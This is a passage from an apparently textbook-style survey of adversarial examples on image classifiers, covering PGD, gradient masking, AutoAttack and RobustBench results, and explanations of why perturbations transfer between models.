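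With that many starts, at least one run would very probably have reached a much higher loss if PGD could do so from more than about 0.003% of the ball. This is strong evidence about PGD on ten images, but weaker evidence about other methods, because all 100,000 runs share the same update rule and can share its failures. Croce and Hein later compared Auto-PGD, their version with an adaptive step size, with momentum PGD at seven fixed step sizes, using 1,000 test images on adversarially trained networks, including those of Mądry and colleagues. The fixed-step runs levelled off at a lower average loss at every step size. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations tried, and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

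Similar losses also do not guarantee similar predictions. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The loss is 0.92 and the prediction is right. If the true class gets 0.45 and one other class gets 0.55, the loss falls to 0.80 but the prediction is wrong. Maximising cross-entropy can therefore lead an attack to select a correctly classified point over a misclassified one. Near the decision boundary, even a small difference in loss can change the prediction. On the MNIST network, the choice of starting point determined whether the attack succeeded for nearly 3% of the images.

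PGD provably finds local maxima in a much simpler setting. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, studied a two-layer network with random weights, a squared-error loss and a small ℓ2 budget. They showed that, with high probability, the gradient does not vanish inside the allowed ℓ2 ball and the ball's surface has no saddle points. With a small enough step size η, projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum on the surface in a number of steps proportional to 1/η². The proof requires a hidden layer whose width grows as d^2.5, where d is the number of inputs. For an MNIST digit, that is about 17 million units, ignoring the constant factor. The result covers the network only at the start of training, and the local maximum need not be the global one.

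### Gradients that mislead

All gradient attacks rely on the gradient pointing towards a higher loss. Gradient masking removes that guide without necessarily removing the adversarial examples.

A hypothetical classifier takes one pixel x, rounds it to the nearest tenth, and predicts class A if the rounded value is above 0.45 and class B otherwise. An image with x = 0.52 rounds to 0.5 and belongs to class A. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the input gradient is zero and PGD starting from the clean image never moves. But any value below 0.45 rounds to 0.4 or less and is misclassified, and a budget of 0.1 allows values down to 0.42. A random start within that budget has a 15% chance of falling below 0.45, so random guessing is more effective here than following the gradient.

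The attacker can fix this by keeping the rounding when computing the prediction but treating the rounded value as equal to x when computing the gradient. The gradient now points towards lower x. Three steps of 0.025 take x from 0.52 to 0.495, 0.47 and then 0.445, where the error occurs.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this trick into a general attack called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built, and describe three forms:

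| Form | Typical cause | How to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or numerical instability | BPDA: replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing | A long optimisation loop that cleans up each input | Search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged |

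Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued that their methods withstood white-box attack. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, within the designers' own budgets. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, two fell to 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%.

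The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, where they measured 47% accuracy and found no sign of obfuscated gradients. Obfuscated gradients often leave recognisable signs, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or random sampling finding errors that gradient-based attacks miss. Another sign is an attack that fails even with an unlimited perturbation budget, which would let the attacker turn any image into any other. Athalye and colleagues tested only the CIFAR-10 version of this defence, so their finding does not cover the MNIST network.

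### AutoAttack

PGD can fail even when a useful gradient exists, because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes or the fixed step size is unsuitable. Auto-PGD adapts the step size, and the ratio loss, a margin divided by a gap between scores, does not change when the scores are rescaled.

Croce and Hein combined these improvements into AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that requires no tuning:

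- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, targeted at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change causing an error, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Because the attacks work differently, one may succeed where another fails completely, and even equally strong attacks may succeed on different images.

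Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for the other the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 93.52% had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 0% under Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss. Both are first-order attacks that choose steps by the same rule. An arbitrary network that resists a PGD attack on cross-entropy therefore may not resist other gradient attacks.

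The conjecture fares much better on the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained:

| Attack | Uses gradients | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.14% | 98.53% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Yes | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss | Yes | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB, targeted | Yes | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | No | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four together | – | 44.04% | 88.50% |

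On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the three gradient attacks differs by at most half a point. All four attacks together reduce it to less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues found with 20 steps of PGD. The clean accuracies differ slightly from the original ones, so part of that gap may not be due to the attacks.

On MNIST, the gradient-free attack did better than every gradient-based attack, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. The same happened on eight of the nine MNIST models in the study, and on the ninth, Square Attack and a gradient attack both reduced accuracy to 0%. The first layer of Mądry and colleagues' network suggests a cause. They found that only three of its 32 filters did anything, and each of those passed on how far a pixel exceeded a threshold. If a pixel is below the threshold by more than ε, no allowed change can get it through the filter,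 so the network is truly robust to changes there. If the gap is smaller than ε, the attacker can push the pixel over the threshold, but the gradient through that filter is zero until the pixel crosses it.

Repeating PGD attacks, which takes more computation, closes much of the gap. The original test with 100 steps and 20 starts left accuracy at 89.3%, within a point of Square Attack's result, so gradient methods may still be able to find these errors. But the MNIST figures do show that a white-box attacker should not rely on gradients alone, and that a network can resist first-order attacks better than attacks that don't use gradients.

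### Evaluations from 2026

Even on adversarially trained networks, the choice of loss changes the result by several points. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested Auto-PGD with different losses for 100 steps from a single start. On a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.44%, cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 70.28% and the ratio loss left 68.23%. Starting with cross-entropy, steering away from an unlikely class for a few steps, and then switching to the ratio loss left 67.44% in about the same time. The attack that targets several classes in turn left 67.29% but took seven times as long. On a CIFAR-100 network, the gap between cross-entropy alone and the combined method was about five points. Using the losses in the opposite order was consistently less effective, so a good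 start evidently matters as well as a good final loss.

Reducing the number of steps had a smaller effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of the standard 100 and left out FAB, and its accuracies were about half a point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, in which a network can suddenly lose its robustness partway through, much as the FGSM-trained network failed against PGD. On the models that avoided this collapse, FAB and Square Attack found no errors that the two Auto-PGD attacks had missed. The paper's own fast method averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over four runs. In its comparison, only a multi-step method that needed several times as much compute did better.

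Another approach is to look at the path PGD takes as well as the final prediction. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2, had similar average loss curves, ending 0.052 apart. But their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%, respectively. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness.

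That contrast is overstated, because Durgule recorded the loss curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks also had similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). The experiment does clearly show that robustness at one budget can be almost useless for predicting robustness at a larger one. It also casts doubt on smooth gradients as a sign of robustness. Early in the attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at the smaller budget and 0.198 for the other, which was slightly more robust at ε = 0.1 and far more robust at ε = 0.2. Durgule tested only one small architecture, using a PGD attack with three starts, and did not check the results with AutoAttack.

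### The RobustBench standings

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defences by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for them, starting with the AutoAttack result. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced it, excludes models with zero input gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. These restrictions closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradient.

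In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th of 99 entries, with its robust accuracy still at 44.04%, and an ordinary network ranked last, at 0%. For all but four entries, the lowest known accuracy was within half a percentage point of the AutoAttack result. This agreement is reassuring, but it partly reflects how much effort people have put into attacking each model, because the two figures stay the same if nobody has tested for a weakness that AutoAttack misses.

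The exceptions show how AutoAttack can overestimate robustness:

| CIFAR-10 defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, added to another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus examples crafted on the network it was built from |
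| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Auto-PGD plus 30 runs of Square Attack |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. It appeared to raise the top network's robust accuracy by 1.57 points under plain AutoAttack, but when the attackers used BPDA, the modified network scored 0.61 points below the original. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists the best network at 42.67% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse appeared to raise this to 44.78%, but the adaptive attack lowered it to 42.25%.

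ImageNet results therefore need careful interpretation. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, reports a top AutoAttack accuracy of 62.12% at ε = 4/255, from a model with 78.80% clean accuracy. That model also uses MeanSparse, and the 62.12% is its plain AutoAttack score.

### What "universal" can still mean

PGD remains the usual reference attack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still cites the argument of Mądry and colleagues as the reason, describing PGD with random restarts as an approximation of the strongest first-order adversary. That description is reasonable for networks trained against PGD, provided the attacker also tries several losses and adjusts the step size. After more than eight years of new attacks, the lowest known accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues is less than two points below the result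 they reported.

PGD cannot reasonably be called the strongest first-order attack against every network. Defences with masked gradients have repeatedly withstood standard PGD, then failed when the attacker made a small change to the loss or to how the gradient was computed. Robustness to first-order attacks also applies only to the kind of perturbation used in training. Athalye and colleagues point out that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection under other norms, and protection can disappear quickly beyond the perturbation size used in training, as it did in Durgule's networks.

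For a few networks, a mathematical proof limits how much further a stronger attack could lower accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, so no attack within the budget can lower it by more than another 0.4 points. On an MNIST network with a proven minimum of 93.32%, Croce and Hein's best gradient attack lowered accuracy to 94.88%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 93.97%. Both networks were trained with methods designed to make such proofs possible, and the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The much more accurate networks at the top of the leaderboard have no comparable proof, so their robust accuracies remain upper bounds.

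## Why perturbations transfer: aligned gradients and nearby decision boundaries

PGD run on a surrogate model doesn't use the target model, but the resulting perturbation often raises the target's loss too. One main explanation compares the two models' input gradients at the clean image. The other compares their decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's prediction changes from one class to another.

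### How much of the gain carries over

Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the target's loss on the perturbed image, and they approximate that loss as linear. Let g be the target's input gradient and h the surrogate's, both at the clean image. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change for the surrogate is ε · h / ‖h‖₂. It raises the target's loss by

ε (g · h) / ‖h‖₂ = ε‖g‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would gain ε‖g‖₂, so the transfer attack achieves cos θ times the white-box gain. With a cosine of 0.5, the attacker needs twice the budget for the same effect. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

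Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. Suppose the target's gradient is (4, −1, 2) and the surrogate's is (1, 1, 3). The surrogate's signs are all positive, so the target's loss rises by ε(4 − 1 + 2) = 5ε. A white-box attack would raise it by 7ε, so the transfer attack achieves 71% of the possible gain, although the cosine similarity between the gradients is only 0.59. The wrong sign on the second pixel reduces the gain only a little because the target is least sensitive to that pixel.

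The cosine can also overstate transfer. If the target's gradient is (3, −2, −2) and the surrogate's is (10, 1, 1), the cosine is 0.62, but the surrogate's sign step lowers the target's loss by ε. The cosine therefore measures transfer exactly for ℓ2 attacks on a linear loss, but only roughly for ℓ∞ attacks.

Even a small cosine between two models' gradients can help an attack transfer when images have many pixels. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with any given gradient. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.05 are almost perpendicular, yet an ℓ2 attack along one raises the other model's loss about 19 times as much as random noise of the same length.

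### Three measures, tested on two digits

Demontis and colleagues use three measures to explain how well an attack transfers:

- **Size of the target's gradient (S).** The larger it is, the more loss a given budget can add, whatever the surrogate.
- **Gradient alignment (R).** This is the cosine in the formula above.
- **Variance of the surrogate's loss (V).** This is how much the loss at the attack point varies between surrogates trained on different samples of the data. If it varies a lot, PGD may climb a peak that exists only in one particular surrogate.

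They tested these on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 MNIST images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, and ran the experiment ten times with new splits. The six kinds of classifier included logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs) and small neural networks. Each kind had a complex version and a simpler one, which was usually more strongly regularised.

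Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients, predicted transfer well. When it was higher, the perturbation crafted on the surrogate was more similar to the white-box perturbation, and the transfer attack caused a larger share of the errors that a white-box attack would cause. Both correlations were statistically significant. However, a black-box attacker cannot use gradient alignment to choose a surrogate, because computing it requires the target's gradient.

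The other two measures only allow comparisons between models of the same kind. Within each kind of model that has gradients, the simpler version had smaller input gradients and withstood white-box attacks better. This pattern did not hold across kinds, since the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Simpler surrogates also had less variable losses, and attacks crafted on them transferred better on average, even when they were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data.

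### Counting the directions that work

If an imperfectly aligned gradient is good enough, many other directions must work too. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many. Suppose an attack must raise the loss by γ to cause an error, using a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε. Under the linear approximation, a direction works if its cosine with the gradient is at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖₂).

(The paper prints this fraction upside down, but only the version here meets the paper's condition.) The paper's lemma states that at most min(d, ⌊1/α²⌋) mutually perpendicular directions can reach this cosine, where d is the number of input dimensions.

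The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. For perpendicular unit vectors r₁, …, rₖ, the squares of g · rᵢ add up to at most ‖g‖₂². Each square is at least α²‖g‖₂², so kα² cannot exceed 1. Rotating k perpendicular axes until they all make the same angle with the gradient reaches this limit, because each axis then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient. If the white-box step raises the loss by five times the amount needed, then α = 1/5 and 25 perpendicular directions work. Doubling the perturbation budget quadruples this number.

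Tramèr and colleagues built such sets of directions on MNIST networks and counted how many caused an error on the surrogate and on a second network. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of up to 5, which is about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly, on a 0-to-1 scale. The table gives averages per image:

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the surrogate | 44.28 | 15.18 |
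| Directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about 15% transferred between the convolutional networks, which are closer to modern image classifiers. Random mixtures of the directions still fooled the convolutional target most of the time, possibly because combining directions with positive weights gives a perturbation closer to the gradient than any single direction is.

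An attack that searched for errors only within the region where the surrogate is exactly linear transferred much less often than a single gradient step. On the fully connected target, its success rate was 17%, compared with 95% for the single step.

### The distance between boundaries

Gradients cannot fully explain transfer, because perturbations also transfer to models without gradients, such as random forests. A random forest combines the votes of decision trees, which compare pixel values with thresholds. Demontis and colleagues found that small perturbations crafted on other models fooled their forests. In one tree, a pixel value above 0.002 led to a prediction of 8 and a lower value led to a prediction of 9. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in most trees.

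Tramèr and colleagues measured boundary positions directly by moving in a straight line from a test image and recording how far they had to go before each model's prediction changed. They used three directions: towards the nearest test image of another class, along an adversarial perturbation, and towards a random input that the model puts in another class. The difference between two models' distances is the gap between their boundaries in that direction.

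For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller in all three directions than the distance from the image to the boundary. In the direction of another class, the logistic classifier's boundary was about 4 units from the image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of that boundary. A perturbation that goes a little beyond the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross the target's as well. This fits the 2013 MNIST experiment, in which the same perturbations transferred far more often once they were scaled up.

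Adversarial training widened the gap between the surrogate's and target's boundaries without preventing transfer. In the adversarial direction, the average distance to the surrogate's boundary was 1.64. The average gap between that boundary and the target's was 0.32 for an ordinary target and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. Adding 1.64 and 0.63 gives 2.27, less than half the perturbation length of 5. These are averages, so some images may be much farther from the boundary. Of the surrogates, only the SVM had much larger gaps in its adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because SVM training fits a separate classifier for each digit.

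### Why transfer can be one-sided

The gap between two boundaries is the same whichever model comes first, and so is the cosine between two gradients. Transfer rates often are not. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked ImageNet classifiers with five sign steps and a budget of 15/255. They used only images that all the models classified correctly:

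| Models A and B | Crafted on A, tested on B | Crafted on B, tested on A |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-13 | 58.0% | 26.8% |
| DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 | 58.7% | 15.9% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric.

Similarity between models is symmetric, so it cannot fully explain why attacks transfer in one direction and not the other, but nearby boundaries can produce this asymmetry. Suppose that in some direction model A's boundary is 1.0 from the image and model B's is 1.4. The gap between them is 0.4 whichever model the attacker starts from. If both models' gradients point in that direction and the budget is 1.2, attacks built on either model fool A but not B. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir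 and Elovici, 2021) makes the general point that whether an example transfers depends only on which side of the target's boundary it lands.

The linear formula is not symmetric either, because the gain depends on the target's gradient size as well as on the cosine. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, tested the role of gradient size on pairs of small MNIST networks. Both networks in a pair had the same design and the same initial weights, but training gave them input gradients of different lengths:

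| Gradient lengths | From the smaller-gradient network | From the larger-gradient network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| 0.1 and 3.0 | 78.3% | 27.8% |
| 0.1 and 5.0 | 75.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 and 7.0 | 76.8% | 14.3% |

Adam and colleagues attribute the asymmetry at least partly to the difference in gradient size, but the results do not support the idea that a larger gradient makes the target easier to fool. In the middle column, the success rate barely changes as the target's gradient grows 14-fold. In the last column, the target's gradient length is always 0.1, and the success rate falls as the surrogate's gradient grows. With a linear loss, the length of the surrogate's gradient should make no difference, so something else must change with it, such as the gradient's direction or how quickly it varies. The results fit the claim that smooth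 surrogates work better.

Transfer can also depend heavily on the image. Katzir and Elovici crafted 100 perturbations for each of 1,000 MNIST images and tested them on 100 networks that differed from the surrogate only in their random initial weights. The average success rate was 8%. Rates varied much less between perturbations of the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) than across the whole set (0.18). On CIFAR-10 the average was 36%.

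They then crafted matching perturbations on two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their initial weights. When they excluded perturbations that fooled none of the targets, the two versions had the same outcome only 27% of the time. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular example will transfer, and that this makes transfer attacks unattractive to anyone who cannot risk a failure. But their method stops very close to the surrogate's boundary, which makes transfer rare and hard to predict. Their results are much less informative about attacks that use a whole budget to go well past the boundary.

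### Where the linear approximation fails

Opposed gradients should prevent transfer if the loss is linear, since any step that hurts one model would help the other. Adam and colleagues trained pairs of MNIST networks to have particular gradient angles while keeping the gradient lengths similar. They then attacked each network using its partner as the surrogate:

| Gradients trained to be | Average cosine on test images | Success rate in each direction |
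|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.21 | 26.8%, 31.1% |
| Parallel | Not reported | 72.0%, 74.1% |
| Perpendicular | 0.00 | 11.7%, 13.3% |
| Opposed | −0.91 | 43.5%, 48.7% |

The first three rows support the linear account, and they are stronger evidence than a correlation because the angle was set by training. The last row contradicts that account, because networks with opposed gradients shared more adversarial examples than unconstrained networks did.

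A curved loss can produce this result. Let u be the change to one pixel, and suppose the surrogate's loss is u and the target's is −u + 3u². At u = 0 the gradients are 1 and −1, so they point in opposite directions. An attack on the surrogate increases u. A step of 0.1 lowers the target's loss by 0.07, as the linear account predicts, but a step of 1 raises it by 2. Adam and colleagues suggest that the attack may similarly pass over a peak in the target's confidence and come down the other side. They used a budget of 1.0, which they call unconventionally large. If the pixels were on a 0-to-1 scale, that budget would permit any change, so the linear approximation was unlikely to hold.

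Curvature also matters on ImageNet. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different ImageNet models are almost perpendicular for most images, but that the models' decision boundaries line up very well when plotted in a plane containing one model's gradient. The models evidently have much in common that the gradient at the clean image doesn't capture.

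Wu and colleagues' explanation is that part of a network's gradient is noise that other networks do not share. They averaged the surrogate's gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Averaging raised the gradient's cosine similarity to the target's gradient, and the similarity kept rising as they added copies. They also split one ResNet-34 gradient into the averaged direction and a remainder. A small step in either direction changed ResNet-34's prediction for the example image. DenseNet-121's prediction changed easily in the averaged direction, but even a large step along the remainder did not change it. Using averaged gradients in the attack raised the success rate from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 from 62.2% to 82.2%, with the same number of gradient computations.

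*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) tests alignment on ImageNet using a target VGG-16 trained so that its gradients are misaligned with those of an ordinary VGG-16. Attacks crafted on other ImageNet architectures fooled this network less often than the ordinary one for every combination of attack and surrogate tested. This suggests that alignment matters at this scale too, although the training could also have changed the size or smoothness of the gradients.

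### Bounds on transfer

*TRS* (2021), a paper on making groups of models less likely to share errors, derives limits on transfer that allow for curvature. It calls a model β-smooth if its input gradient never changes by more than β times the ℓ2 distance moved. A linear loss has β = 0. For a targeted attack with an ℓ2 budget, the probability of transfer is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + s)/2)) − βε²],

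provided the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on clean images, ℓ is the lowest loss either model has on the attacker's chosen class before the attack, B is the largest gradient length, and s is the highest cosine between the two gradients at any input.

When ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 5, εB = 1 and there is no curvature (β = 0), the bound is 3.3% for parallel gradients (s = 1) and 3.0% for perpendicular ones (s = 0). If βε² is 2.5 instead, the bounds rise to 20% and 12.6%. Perpendicular gradients lower the bound in both cases, but they guarantee little unless the models are also smooth.

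The paper also gives a lower bound on transfer that rises as the gradients become more similar, but it guarantees very little for real networks. Suppose the attack always works on the surrogate, neither model makes mistakes on clean images, and a term that depends on the target is negligible, as the paper argues it is. The bound is then at most 1 − √(2 − 2s′), where s′ is the lowest cosine at any input, so it is positive only if s′ is above 0.5. The unconstrained MNIST networks of Adam and colleagues had an average cosine of 0.21, and the ImageNet gradients were close to perpendicular. Perturbations still transferred between both kinds of network, so the bound does not explain that transfer.

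The experiments in *TRS* also suggest that separating gradients is not enough. On MNIST, a group of networks trained only to have perpendicular gradients scored 0.0% under PGD with ε = 0.1, while one trained for both perpendicular gradients and smoothness scored 93.0%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01, the scores were 0.0% and 50.5%. However, these were white-box attacks on the whole group, and smoothness makes each network harder to attack on its own, so the improvement cannot all be credited to reduced transfer.

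### Are simpler surrogates better?

Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to use simple, strongly regularised surrogates. Wu and colleagues found some support for this in deeper networks. On MNIST, FGSM examples from a linear classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers 62.9% of the time, compared with 29.2% for examples from one with eight. Accurate models with relatively few parameters worked best among the ImageNet surrogates they tried against VGG-19.

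A surrogate can also be too simple. LeNet, an early convolutional network, reached only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its perturbations fooled ResNet-20 30.8% of the time. Perturbations from the far larger and more accurate DenseNet fooled it 92.9% of the time. Even among accurate models, the shallower surrogate is not always better. Perturbations from ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than those from the shallower ResNet-44.

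Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute such exceptions to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. They measure smoothness by the strongest curvature of the loss around each image, averaged over images. Training methods that make a surrogate smoother can also turn its gradients away from the target's. Adversarial training does both, so it improves transfer from the surrogate when the training perturbations are small and reduces it when they are large.

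They compared several ways of training the same surrogate, using PGD with a budget of 4/255. These are the success rates against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Penalty on the loss's input gradient | 63.7% | 31.7% |
| Penalty on the scores' input gradients | 84.1% | 37.3% |
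| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 88.5% | 29.7% |
| SAM and the penalty on the scores' gradients | 91.5% | 46.3% |
| Heavy CutMix | 15.1% | 6.3% |

SAM looks for weights whose training loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It smooths the loss around the image less than the two gradient penalties do, but Zhang and colleagues found that it aligns gradients better. SAM was the best single method on CIFAR-10, but both penalties beat it on ImageNette. Combining SAM with a penalty worked best on both datasets. The penalty on the loss's gradient made the surrogate smoother but lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10, contrary to the simple rule that smoother surrogates transfer better.

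CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, is a common way to improve accuracy on new images. Zhang and colleagues found that, among methods of this kind, those that generalised best produced the worst surrogates. This counts against Wu and colleagues' suggestion that accurate models transfer well because their boundaries all approximate the true one. Tramèr and colleagues showed that two models can be accurate without sharing weaknesses, using an artificial version of MNIST where linear and quadratic classifiers failed on different perturbations.

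## Why perturbations transfer: shared features of the data, and cases where transfer fails

Aligned gradients and nearby decision boundaries describe what two models have in common, but they do not explain why models trained separately end up alike. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the training data. Their argument has four steps:

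1. Image datasets contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse.
2. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that predicts the label, robust or not.
3. Networks trained on separate samples from the same source learn similar non-robust features.
4. A perturbation that reverses these features for one network therefore tends to fool the others as well.

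### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

average of [ min y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] > 0.

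A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose each image consists of two independent, normally distributed values, a and b. In one class a averages 1 and b averages 0.1, and in the other they average −1 and −0.1. The standard deviation is 1 for a and 0.05 for b. The sign of a predicts the class correctly 84% of the time, and the sign of b does so 98% of the time. The best rule combining them uses the sign of a + 40b and is correct 98.7% of the time. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, an attacker can move the average of b from 0.1 to −0.1, but the average of a only from 1 to 0.8. Only a is robust, and the accuracy of the combined rule falls to about 8%. Two models trained on separate samples would both learn weights close to 1 and 40, so the same perturbation would fool both.

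### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and then used targeted PGD to push each training image into another class t. They labelled the perturbed image t. On CIFAR-10 the attack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, or about 2/255 per pixel value if spread evenly, so to a person the images looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on clean images with the correct labels:

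| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and given its label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list and given its label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet column is harder to interpret because the dataset merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups, and 118 of those classes are dog breeds. A network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% unless the test set corrects for the imbalance.

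Random relabelling also doesn't fully prevent a network from learning from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its connection with the label, but a perturbation towards "cat" can still raise the feature by 0.1, and a network could learn from that small difference. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy on a randomly relabelled dataset to robust features.

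Shifting every label to the next class rules out robust features as the explanation for correct predictions, because those features are now consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that relied on them would also give clean test images the shifted label. The CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of clean test images and the correct label to 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues crafted the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 65.5% shifted and 5.8% correct.

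They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. Ordinary training on the adjusted images gave a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. Adversarial training still did much better, at 82.5%, but the experiment shows that changing only the data can make a network considerably more robust.

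Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with the ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on clean images. They also attacked ordinary networks of the same architectures with examples crafted on the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the shifted-label images were also more susceptible to the transfer attack, including when it was targeted. The accuracy measurement involves no transfer attack, so this link isn't true by definition. But five architectures and one surrogate are a small sample, and an architecture's general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both its accuracy and its susceptibility.

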